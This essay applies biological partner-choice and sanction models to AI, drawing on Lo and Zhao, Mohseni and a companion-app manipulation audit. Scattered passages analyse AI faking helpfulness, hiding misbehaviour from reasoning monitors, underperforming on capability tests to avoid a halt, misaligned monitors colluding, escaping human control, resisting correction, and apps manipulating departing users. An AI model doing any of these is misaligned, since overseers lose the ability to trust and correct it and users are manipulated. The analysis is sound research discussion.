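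When a subscriber cancels, the loss reaches the right model lineage but is tiny. If a model has 10 million subscribers, one cancellation costs it a ten-millionth of its revenue, whereas a soybean can halve the reproduction of the bacteria in a nodule. A nodule also serves only one plant, so that plant's response determines how well its bacteria do, while an AI model serves people with different interests. Suppose the model harms 300,000 of its 10 million subscribers, and all of them notice and leave. Revenue falls by 3%. If the same behaviour makes the remaining subscribers spend 4% more, total revenue ends up higher than before.

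Some punishments in nature change how a partner behaves the next time. Jandér and Herre cite research in which punishing a cheating cleaner fish made it more cooperative with the same client later. Similarly, a user can correct a chatbot and get better answers for the rest of the conversation. The correction affects other users only if the company uses it in training, and the company decides which version of the chatbot to copy next.

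Choice and sanctions also work only while the AI needs something that people can withhold, as Mohseni stresses.

### Flattery

Detection is the hardest condition to meet. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company's tests before release had not stopped the update, and the problem was detected only once the public was using it. The withdrawal removed the flattering version for everybody, including any users who liked it. If each user had been left to choose, those users could have kept it, and their fees would have supported it.

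Flattery defeats partner choice because users rely on their own approval to detect bad partners, and flattery wins that approval. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound wants good advice, but judges the answer partly by how it feels to read. An assistant that praises a bad plan may get a better rating than one that finds the flaw. When the business fails months later, the user may blame the market rather than the advice.

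Legumes face a similar problem. Rhizobia use chemical signals to enter a root, and *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* explains that bacteria that fix no nitrogen can acquire these signals by picking up genes from strains that do. Recognising a partner by its signals is therefore unreliable, and the host needs a way to assess the nitrogen supply itself, which a strain can't fake.

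People can sometimes do the equivalent. A programmer can run the code, and a translator can have a second person check the text. Ratings given straight after a conversation are closer to the chemical signal. Advice on health, money or relationships is harder to check, because the results come late and have many causes.

Small failings are even harder to detect. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, point out that if a slightly less helpful partner can turn the effort it saves into extra reproduction, sanctions must respond to slight differences in how much partners help. People noticed that the GPT-4o update was flattering, but a version that slanted its advice only slightly towards what users hoped to hear would have been much harder to notice.

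### How accurate people would have to be

Lo and Zhao use a model built around rare disasters to work out how good human judgement would have to be for selection to favour helpful AI. Instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault, attack or power failure can hit them all at once. After such a shock, people restore some of them. If people prefer to restore instances that have been helping, then helping puts an instance at a slight disadvantage in every ordinary cycle of training and deployment but makes it more likely to be restored after a shock.

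When people offer nothing except restoration, selection favours a lineage whose instances help people a share *f* of the time, where

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*a*/*r*

and *f* stays between 0 and 1. Here *p* is the chance of a shock in each cycle, and *c* is the share of its earnings that an instance gives up by helping. The accuracy of human targeting, *s*, is the probability that people restore a helpful instance, and they restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. A coin toss gives *s* = 0.5. The term *r* equals 2*s* − 1, the gap between these two probabilities. Finally, *a* is the AI's ability to restore itself, relative to what people can do for it.

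The first term is the value of the insurance. To derive it, suppose that people target perfectly and the AI can't restore itself. After a shock, only the helpful share *f* of the lineage survives. In an ordinary cycle, the lineage's growth is 1 − *fc* times what it would have been without helping. Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth, which means the highest value of *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *fc*). This is highest at *f* = *p*/*c*.

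If the chance of a shock is 2% and helping reduces growth by 10%, the favoured share of helpers is 20%. A lineage that never helped would vanish at the first shock. One that always helped would survive shocks better than the 20% mixture, but would grow about 5% less per cycle on average, because it would lose the full 10% even in the 98% of cycles without a shock.

The second term in the formula accounts for restoration that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third for restoration that the AI can do without people. Both are subtracted because they weaken the reason to help. The table keeps *p* at 2% and *c* at 10%.

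| Targeting accuracy *s* | Favoured helpful share if the AI can't restore itself | Favoured share if it can do a tenth of what people can (*a* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours no help at all when people's accuracy is about 86% or lower, even if the AI depends on them completely for restoration. Judging correctly five times out of six, which is much better than chance, would therefore not be enough. Once *a* passes about 0.2, selection favours no help at any level of accuracy.

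Oddly, more reliable infrastructure would make AI less helpful. If shocks were half as frequent, the favoured share under perfect targeting would fall from 20% to 10%, because the insurance would be worth less.

Even if 20% of AI instances were helpful, people might not benefit much. Under Lo and Zhao's equation for human growth, people would do better than without AI only if a helpful instance did more than four times as much good as a self-directed one did harm.

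These figures assume that people give no rewards between disasters, but people today pay for AI every month. Lo and Zhao also allow for a reward *B* in ordinary cycles, measured as a fraction of an instance's normal earnings. If *r* × *B* is at least *c*, selection favours helping all the time. At a 10% cost, the reward must be about 11% of normal earnings if accuracy is 95%, 20% if it is 75%, and 50% if it is 60%. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of kinship. Hamilton's rule predicts help between relatives when the benefit, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds the cost.

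Everyday rewards therefore support helpful AI far better than rescue after a disaster does. If the rewards are large, they work even when more mistakes are made in identifying helpful instances. But no reward works at 50% accuracy, because helpful and self-directed instances then receive the same amount, and helping leaves the helpful ones worse off.

### Why targeting is a public good

Checking which AI systems are helpful takes time, but if helpful systems spread, everyone benefits, including people who never checked. Each person is therefore better off leaving the checking to others. Economists call this kind of work a public good, and people tend to provide too little of it.

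Lo and Zhao model a population in which some people target carefully and the rest reward AI systems at random. With the figures above and no self-restoration, at least 71% of people have to target before selection favours any helpful behaviour, even if those who target never make a mistake. If they are right 95% of the time, the minimum rises to 79%. Below the minimum, people who target spend effort on checking without any benefit.

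Above that level, the outcome depends on how much of the benefit goes only to people who check. If everyone shares the benefit equally, careful people always do slightly worse than careless ones, so targeting dies out and helpful AI disappears too. If careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves, targeting can sustain itself, because more checking makes AI more helpful, which increases the private gain from checking. But a population that starts below a critical mass of careful people can lose the habit, even though everyone would have been better off keeping it.

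Plants do not have this difficulty, because sanctions benefit the individuals that carry them out, as a second model by West and colleagues shows. A fig tree that drops a fig without pollen saves the sugar it would have put into that fig, whether or not other trees do the same. Jandér and Herre suspect that this saving is the immediate reason trees drop such figs. Restraining wasps that cheat is a by-product.

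People are partly in the tree's position. A programmer who abandons an assistant that breaks code benefits immediately, so they don't need public spirit to do it. Other kinds of checking are a public good, such as finding out whether an assistant misleads other users or harms people who never use it. Someone who leaves a flattering assistant for a more honest one may even be worse off at first, because they give up something pleasant.

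Lo and Zhao treat careful targeting as a trait that parents pass to children, so it spreads or disappears over generations. This is the least realistic part of their argument, since people can change how they choose software in an afternoon. Free riding can still happen without genetic inheritance, though, and a population could stop checking much faster than the model implies. The model also excludes some possible solutions. Societies already pay for shared inspection of food and medicines, and an agency that tested AI systems for everyone would spare individuals most of the work of checking. How accurately people chose would then depend on how good the agency was and whether they followed its advice.

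### Penalties that reward faking

Lo and Zhao test whether harsher punishment can make up for imperfect checking by letting people cut the number of copies made of any instance they judge to be self-directed. They compare four kinds of instance: those that really help, those that serve only themselves, those that serve themselves but give up some benefit to look helpful, and those that give up some benefit to copy themselves beyond human control.

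In one example, helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, faking help by 15%, and escaping by 20%, and people misjudge one instance in ten. Self-serving instances grow fastest when the penalty is a 10% cut in copies, helpful ones when it is 30%, and fakers when it is 90%. Heavy penalties favor fakers because fakers avoid punishment altogether, while helpful instances are sometimes punished by mistake. Helpful instances grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

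That range depends on faking being a greater burden than helping. In the same example, if the burden of faking were below about 11%, no penalty would make real help the more successful strategy. Flattery probably takes little effort, since agreeing with a user is less work than finding the error in the user's reasoning. A policy of punishing unpopular assistants could therefore favour flatterers, however severe it was. Better measurement can change this by making faking harder, just as a strain that only sends the right signals is unlikely to succeed with a plant that responds to delivered nitrogen.

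Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it.

### What the model leaves out

Lo and Zhao assume that accuracy (*s*) is never worse than chance, but flattery can push it below chance. If 60% of users reward the assistant that flatters them and 40% reward the one that corrects them, *s* is 0.4, and rewards meant to favour helpful systems favour flattering ones instead. Larger rewards make the problem worse. The model gives users no way to detect the problem, because rewarding flattery feels to them like rewarding good service.

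They also assume that instances of a lineage act independently, some helping while others look after themselves. This is doubtful for identical copies, because a training change alters all of them together, as the GPT-4o update did. In the extreme case where all instances act alike in each cycle, selection under Lo and Zhao's growth formula favours either always helping or never helping. With a 2% chance of a shock, a 10% cost and no self-restoration, always helping is favoured only if targeting accuracy is above about 99.4%. At 95% accuracy, independent instances would help 15% of the time, while instances that act alike would never help.

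After a failure, a company would normally restore the whole model, not individual instances. The arithmetic would still be the same if people restored each lineage in proportion to how often it had helped. If they instead restored any lineage that passed some minimum standard, selection would favour lineages that just passed it.

Lo and Zhao acknowledge several other gaps. In reality, the public's choices affect which AI systems are copied only through companies, which may keep a model for reasons its users never see. The model does not cover systems that anticipate human judgement and plan around it. No one has measured the chance of a shock, the cost of helping or the accuracy of human judgement, and the value of *p*/*c* depends on how long a cycle is. The thresholds should be read as conditions under which the mechanism works rather than as forecasts.

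Selection of this kind is also slow. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, an AI population whose environment had changed typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to come close to the newly favoured share. With cycles of three months to a year, the fastest case would take at least 150 years. Engineers would have rewritten the policies long before then, so their aims will matter more in the near term than the share that selection would eventually favour.

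## What happens when one partner no longer needs the other

If one partner stops needing what the other supplies, partner choice and sanctions lose their force. Nearly all complex cells rely on mitochondria, but *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of chinchillas, has none. Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues searched its genes for any sign of mitochondria and reported their absence in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (2016).

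Mitochondria use oxygen to release energy from food. Microbes that live with little oxygen often get their energy in other ways, but they usually keep a shrunken mitochondrion, which still does other jobs (Karnkowska and Hampl 2016, *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*). The most common is making iron-sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many essential proteins contain. *Monocercomonoides* has no mitochondrion, and one of its ancestors picked up bacterial genes for another way of making these clusters. A relative, *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, carries the same borrowed genes but still has a remnant, which helps process amino acids. The replacement therefore probably came before the loss of the mitochondrion, and *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* makes the same inference. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*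 (Novák, Treitli and colleagues 2023) reports two related species that also lack mitochondria and dates the loss to about 100 million years ago.

American horses became redundant much faster. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell 88%, from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960. Kilby attributes the decline to machines taking over farming and transport. Government surveys left out recreational horses, so the 1960 figure is probably too low. Numbers rose again as recreational riding grew, and an industry survey estimated 9.2 million horses in 2003.

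A partnership can survive after one partner finds a substitute for the other. Karnkowska and Hampl stress that cells rarely lose an organelle, and the one known loss of mitochondria took a series of unlikely steps. *Entamoeba histolytica*, a human parasite, very probably makes its iron-sulphur clusters outside its mitochondrial remnant and gets no energy from the remnant. It keeps the remnant anyway, probably because it needs the remnant's sulphur compounds to form cysts. Horses were also left with one job, giving people pleasure, and people set the terms. In 2006 the Bureau of Land Management was trying to hold the number of wild horses and burros on federal land to about 28,000 by removing the surplus and using birth control.

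Mohseni responds to people who point out that very unequal partners, such as cells and mitochondria or farmers and livestock, can stay together. He thinks such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. If AI became the stronger partner and the second reason applied, people would be in the position of livestock.

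### What bargaining guarantees

Suppose a farmer has always watered his fields from his own well. A company drills a deeper well next door that can drain his, then offers to sell him water. If he refuses, his crops die. He accepts, and both sides do better than they would have without a deal, but he is poorer than before the company arrived.

The farmer's no-interaction baseline is his earlier life. His disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, is the dead crops. Mohseni's argument depends on the difference between the two. Biologists define mutualism relative to the no-interaction baseline, but bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point. People could therefore reach a peaceful agreement with AI, prefer it to any alternative still open to them, and still be worse off than if AI had never existed.

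In his model, people get a share *x* of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | Capability: how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources when fully productive |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of that productivity it keeps without human support |
| α | Alignment: the weight it gives to the human payoff, from 0 to 1 |
| x̄ | The share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
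| x_h | The share that makes people as well off as they were before AI |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | What people can make the AI lose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its maximum output |

For his calculations, Mohseni sets the human payoff at 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of resources people hold and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, *s* is 1 and people hold everything, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them to reach 0.63, so x_h is 0.25.

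Suppose δ is 0.5, so people would be left with 0.32 if bargaining failed, and the AI could produce half its maximum output alone. An agreement that gives people 15% of the resources raises their payoff to 0.45 and, if 15% is enough to sustain their support, leaves the AI with 85% of its maximum output. Each side does better than it would without an agreement, but people have lost more than a quarter of what they had before AI.

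### What an indifferent AI would pay

An AI that gives no weight to human welfare (α = 0) will give people resources only as payment for their support. Working alone with all the resources, it produces θκ. If people get a share *x* that is large enough to sustain their support, it produces (1 − *x*)κ. It gains from the partnership only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so it will always give up less than 1 − θ. People need more than x_h. A share that benefits both sides exists only when

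θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where max means the larger of the two. With x_h at 0.25 and x̄ no larger, the limit is θ = 0.75. An AI with θ at 0.6 would pay up to 40% of the resources, which leaves room for a deal that gives people more than the 25% they need. At 0.8 it would pay at most 20%, and no deal can restore what people had. If human institutions needed 30% to keep going, the limit would fall to 0.7.

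The condition does not include the AI's capability. An AI that became ten times as capable would produce ten times as much both with and without human help, so the largest share of its output it would give up for that help would stay the same. The threat comes from independence, which Mohseni assumes will grow along with capability. He names two things that would end dependence: AI that can do all the work people do and robots that can run the supply chain for computing. He also accepts that the economy might keep creating new tasks for people, in which case θ might never reach 1.

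*Entamoeba* kept a remnant of its mitochondria for one job, which gives some reason to doubt that AI will become completely independent of people. But companies are trying to automate as much human work as they can, whereas no microbe was trying to replace its mitochondria. AI could also stop helping people long before θ reaches Mohseni's limit. In Lo and Zhao's example, selection favours AI that gives no help once AI can do about a fifth as much as people can to restore it after a disaster.

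Staying below the limit makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. The split also depends on bargaining power, which in the model covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. Suppose an AI with nearly all the bargaining power depends on people completely (θ = 0), and 5% of the resources is enough to keep people working. The AI will give them only enough to make them prefer the deal to no deal. If δ is 0.5, that is a payoff of 0.32, half of what they had before AI.

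Mohseni also follows one imagined path along which AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. On that path x_h is one third, so the limit on θ is about 0.67. But an indifferent AI stops leaving people better off when θ is only about 0.34, because its bargaining power has risen by then. He chose the path to illustrate the model, so the gap between the two figures is not a forecast.

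People also have leverage because they can do damage. If bargaining fails, they might cut off power, destroy equipment or seize assets, and γ measures the AI's resulting loss. An indifferent AI will leave people above their baseline only if 1 − θ + γ is greater than x_h. At full independence, people who need a quarter of the resources would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of the AI's maximum output. The AI would then be better off if people did not exist, so the relationship would be deterrence rather than mutualism. Deterrence also weakens as AI grows, since the power to destroy five units of output is a serious threat to an AI that produces ten but a minor one to an AI that produces a thousand.

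### How much the AI would have to care

Once AI needs nothing from people and has little to fear from them, they stay above their baseline only if it gives their welfare enough weight. To leave people the share x_h, a fully independent AI gives up κx_h of its own goal, which it counts with weight 1 − α. In return, people get their old payoff of 0.63, which it counts with weight α. The arrangement is worth it to the AI only if

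α > κx_h ÷ (κx_h + 0.63)

This is a minimum however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it has to care somewhat more, because only its care then raises the human share. In the table, x_h stays at 0.25.

| Capability κ | Minimum α under any bargain | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

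These numbers depend on the units. If someone measured the AI's output in units ten times as large, κ would drop from 10 to 1 and the minimum α from 0.80 to 0.28, although the AI would be the same. Nobody can therefore test a real system's alignment against the 0.8 figure. But in any fixed units, the required α approaches 1 as κ rises, which is the claim Mohseni defends.

It rests on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what that unit is worth to people at their old standard of living. For example, an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer, but one that wants to keep a single power station running safely would lose little by giving up a spare field or river. The instrumental convergence argument partly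 supports the premise, but it does not establish that AI systems will have open-ended goals.

Mohseni tested how much this premise matters by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. About 42% of the combinations required an α of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, compared with none when it did not. Exchange alone was enough in 37% of combinations either way. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

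An AI may also care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as good ratings. Mohseni shows that this lowers its effective alignment. If α is 0.9 but only a tenth of what the AI cares about varies with people's welfare, it bargains like an AI with an α of 0.47. Training a flattering assistant to value its users' approval more strongly would do little to protect them.

### Keeping AI aligned

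Care has a price, because an AI that leaves resources to people has less for its own goal. Mohseni assumes that AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share x_a and keeps the rest. A misaligned one leaves nothing, but monitors catch it with probability *q* and then take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread when

σ*q* < x_a

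Misaligned variants spread when the expected sanction is smaller than the share of resources that aligned variants leave to humans. Suppose aligned variants leave 25%. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 40% of their resources, the expected sanction is 20%, and misaligned variants take over. If the monitors take 60%, the expected sanction is 30%, and misaligned variants die out.

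When monitors remove every variant they catch, the calculation is the same as for faults that testers miss. A variant that keeps the quarter its rivals give away has a third more to grow with, so it spreads if monitors catch fewer than one in four such variants.

The outcome is worse if AI systems do the monitoring and misaligned monitors don't flag each other. Suppose a fully aligned set of monitors would catch 80% of misaligned variants, and the penalty is 60%. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below about 48% of the population and take over if they start above it. A single generous AI cannot make up for the others, because it shrinks relative to those that give less.

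AI systems today do not grow by saving what they earn. Companies decide how many copies to run, and Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a model as a sanction. His condition applies to present systems only to the extent that companies copy whatever brings in the most resources and do not notice or care about the harm to other people.

People might instead stop developing more independent AI while they still have leverage. In Mohseni's account, both sides could gain if AI became more capable and kept giving people a good share, but a promise made now may not bind a much stronger AI later. In one of his examples, people who face an AI that doesn't care about them halt development in 65% of the possible later situations, even though some division of the gains would have left at least one side better off and neither worse off. Raising α, the degree to which the AI cares about people,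 to 0.8 increases this to 86%, because a more caring AI gives people a better deal at the start and so gives them more to lose. Further increases remove the problem only once α passes about 0.995. An AI that could bind itself to later terms would also solve it, and Mohseni argues for building the means to do this while people can still refuse to continue.

Halting also requires knowing how capable an AI is. If people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, every capable AI that values continuing has a reason to perform badly on tests. This is true of aligned and misaligned AIs alike, so catching an AI doing this would not show that it was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against making capability the only ground for a halt. The argument assumes that the AI understands what the test is for and loses little by hiding its ability. He cites experiments showing that language models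 can deliberately underperform when told to.

### Trade with an AI that is better at everything

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives an economist's reason for thinking that people could stay useful. In his example, an AI can use the same computing power to produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same appointment and would produce less doing anything else. The economy gets $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, but less than $1,200 if the AI sees the patient and the doctor does other work, so the doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times better at it.

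Economists call this comparative advantage. It works here because computing power is scarce and people don't need it to do their jobs. But people and data centres both use energy and land, and Smith accepts that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. When he republished the essay in 2026, he complained that many readers had missed this caveat and called for laws to stop AI from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. He suggests the danger is not close because the rising cost of chip factories limits computing power much more than energy does.

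Comparative advantage also does not determine how much people would earn. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that people could have a comparative advantage and still be left with only a few jobs at a fraction of today's wages. Mohseni makes the same objection with his model. If people contribute anything, θ is below 1, but they stay above their baseline only if their contribution is worth more than the share they need. If human work adds 5% to what AI can produce and people need 25% of the resources, trade will not provide that 25%. Competition among AI systems to work with people would raise people's share, but never above the 5%.

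Smith and Mohseni disagree less than this suggests. Smith assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and one of his worries is that AI could come to own its means of production. Mohseni models that situation. While people own the AI, Smith's argument gives good reason to expect that many of them will have work, but how well everyone lives also depends on which people own it.

### Growth, and AI that leaves people alone

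If AI makes the economy vastly larger, people might need only a tiny part of it to live as well as before. In the model, this holds up to a point. When AI makes resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, the share people need, x_h, falls to 1%, and an indifferent AI could profitably give them that share until its independence, θ, reached 0.99. A fully independent AI would also need to care less about people. With AI capability, κ, at 100, the minimum level of care, α, drops from 0.98 to 0.61. It stays at 0.61 for any κ if human productivity rises as fast as AI capability.

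A fully independent AI that is indifferent to people and has nothing to fear still has no motive to support them, however little they need, because every field it leaves to them reduces its output. In Smith's account, horse numbers collapsed even as feed became cheaper, because city land and the time of the people who looked after the horses became too valuable to spend on them. People also need land, food and energy, and Mohseni argues that technology can reduce the amounts only so far. If people's needs kept shrinking as fast as AI's uses for resources grew, the premise of insatiable goals would be false, and near-perfect alignment would be unnecessary.

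An AI that doesn't need people may also have no reason to bother them. Mohseni attributes a version of this view to Barnett, who argues that satisfying people takes few resources and that an AI with a limited goal gains little by harming them. Mohseni accepts that if the AI takes nothing when bargaining fails, δ is zero and people keep what they had before. The mutualism would end, but nobody would be worse off. People lose if δ is above zero, which can happen without a war if AI outbids them for land or electricity, as an AI with insatiable goals would want to do.

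Even an AI with limited goals may not leave people everything they value, because they may also want the power to correct it. Suppose people value that power as much as material wealth and would use it to correct the AI half the time. If the AI has all the bargaining power and fully achieves its goal when it isn't corrected, it would need an α of at least 0.5 to accept their having that power. If they would correct it nine times in ten, α would have to be at least 0.64. More effective oversight interferes more with the AI's goal, so the AI has to care more about people to accept it.

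### Law and rights for AI

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AIs legal rights as an alternative to controlling them. His example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, it risks being deactivated, and then it could make no more paperclips. If it can own property and sign contracts, it can buy and make them openly, so it has less reason to deceive anyone.

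One critic in the comments replied that an AI would look for ways to cross any legal line whenever doing so benefited it, and that people would have less to offer as AI improved. Barnett answered that people rarely cheat because societies have made sure it doesn't benefit them, and that cheating would spread if it reliably worked. This explains well why law works among people, but it means that the outcome depends on enforcement. His example also depends on the AI being no more capable than a person, since a much more capable AI thief would be harder to deactivate.

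Mohseni discusses two similar proposals. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law that all parties accept matters most, and that people could then live on income from what they own, as retirees do. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that rights to hold property and make contracts would let people and AI systems gain from repeated trade. Salib and Goldstein explicitly exclude the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from harming them.

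Mohseni replies that repeated trade keeps a partner honest only while future trade is worth more than cheating now, and that the gains from trading with people disappear as θ approaches 1. Legal penalties add to γ, so they help as long as dependence and penalties together exceed the share that people need. He also asks who would enforce the law once people have lost their leverage. He thinks the enforcer would have to be either another AI, in which case it would matter whether that AI cared about people, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment.

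He overlooks the possibility that AI systems would enforce the law for their own protection. Few retired people could defend their savings by force, but they keep them partly because everyone else wants property to be safe too. AI systems that traded with one another might also want property to be safe, and might not weaken a rule they all relied on to take the little that people owned. In the model, their response to a thief would count toward γ even if none of them cared about people. This protection would fail if they could treat human property as a separate case, as colonial governments often did when they upheld settlers' property rights but took land from the people already living on it.

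## Companies that decide which AI systems are copied

A fig wasp that finds a good fig leaves more daughters, but an AI model that serves people well gets more copies only when a company decides to run them. The formal models by Mohseni and Lo and Zhao mostly leave out this decision, because in them an AI system's resources fund its own growth. In practice the money goes to a firm, which may spend it on a different model.

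### From training to retirement

Engineers choose the training data, the size of the model and the behaviour they will reward, and executives approve the computing budget. A training run yields many candidates, because engineers save the weights at intervals and then adjust them in different ways. The company keeps the candidate that does best on its own tests and shelves the rest, so users never see most variants.

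The company then chooses whether to release the model, to whom and with what restrictions. Governments can set conditions, but normally nobody outside the company can make it release a model.

The company also sets the price, and the number of running copies depends largely on how much people use the model at that price. Investors can cover the losses when the price is below cost, so a model may spread while losing money. Many users never choose a model. If an airline builds its help desk on one, for example, passengers who ask about a lost bag use the model the airline chose.

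The number of copies doesn't depend only on demand, because chips are scarce. A company divides them between the model people use now, its other products and the training of successors. Suppose an old model earns $4 for each hour that a chip runs it, and a new one earns $6. The company has a reason to move chips to the new model even if users benefit more from the old one, because revenue doesn't include benefits that users don't pay for. Chip makers and cloud providers also influence the number of copies, since they decide how many chips the company can get.

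While people use the model, the company collects data for the next version, such as ratings, conversations, complaints and session lengths. Users contribute more at this step than at any other, but the company decides which signals to reward. Rewarding high ratings could produce a quite different assistant from rewarding long sessions, even with the same conversations.

Finally, the company retires the model, usually because a successor is cheaper or better. It stops running the copies and uses the chips for something else, though it can keep the model file.

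A company chooses what to train and whether to publish a model's weights, but once it publishes them, it gives up most later decisions. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and keep running it after the company has lost interest. Companies can also lose control through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival can do this by asking a model many questions and training its own on the answers, often against the first company's terms of use. The rival doesn't get the weights, but its model picks up some of the original's habits, so flattery could pass from one company's assistant to another's without either company intending it.

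Müller, Steels and Szathmáry stress that selection continues after the developer has finished. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that a developer may select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement or for evading filters, and that markets can reward speed over safety.

### Three parties instead of two

When a wasp brings no pollen to a fig, the tree that loses the seeds is also the one that drops the fig. A commercial AI system involves three parties: the user bears the harm from a bad model, but the company decides whether to drop it. A change to the model spreads when it serves the company's aims, so changes that help users spread only as far as the users' gains return to the company as fees, renewals, useful data or reputation.

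How much a company gains from longer use depends partly on how it makes money. Suppose a conversation costs 2 cents to run. A company that charges a flat monthly subscription loses 2 cents when a user has one more conversation. A company that earns 3 cents from advertising during the same conversation gains 1 cent. Even with the same model and user, only the second company profits directly from longer use. The first has an indirect reason to encourage it, because people who use an app often are more likely to renew.

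A company may have aims other than profit. Its founders may care about science, safety or prestige, and its investors may accept years of losses to gain users. These aims can serve users better or worse than profit does. Either way, the company decides how much users' welfare affects which AI systems are copied.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when users say goodbye to a companion app, a moment when the interests of user and company are likely to differ. Companion apps offer AI characters as friends or romantic partners, and most earn more when people stay longer. In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in long ones. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave while the app can still try to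 keep them.

The researchers audited six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the app's reply. Two researchers classified the replies and agreed almost every time. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none, lowering the average to 31%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In about one in eight, the character refused to let the user go, for example by grabbing their arm.

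The paper's abstract calls the farewells real, but no real users took part in the audit. The conversations were short and the characters were new to the simulated user, so the rates may differ for people who have talked to the same character for months. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, which show advertisements, together produced manipulative replies 43% of the time, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.ai. Apps that show advertisements earn more when users stay longer, which could explain the difference, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five, and five apps are too few to tell.

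The audit cannot show whether anyone at these companies designed the replies. On some apps users write the characters, and a language model trained on fiction may produce a clingy lover without being instructed to. The origin matters little for selection, because clinging will spread if it keeps people in the app and the company keeps whichever version does that best.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion the researchers had built, chose a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 other people imagined using a companion app, saw one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they were to stop using the app.

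| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

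Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did, up to about six times as long. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times, but only the number of messages rose by close to that much.

In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, those who received the hint were much more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye but reported no more enjoyment, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. The hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Some people stayed to object or to be polite. In about three quarters of 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

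These results show that a company can gain time from users who have just said they want to stop, but not that the apps leave users worse off overall. The largest effect was 82 seconds. That would add up to about eight hours a year if it happened every day, which a single session can't establish. De Freitas and others have also found that AI companions can relieve loneliness. A lonely person who loses a minute or two when the app manipulates them into staying may still be better off than with no interaction at all. The relationship could be a mutualism in which the company takes a little more than the user would agree to.

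### Reasons for companies to be helpful

Boudry thinks companies, regulators and consumers all press for AI that is obedient, helpful and cooperative, even to the point of being "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". He also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools.

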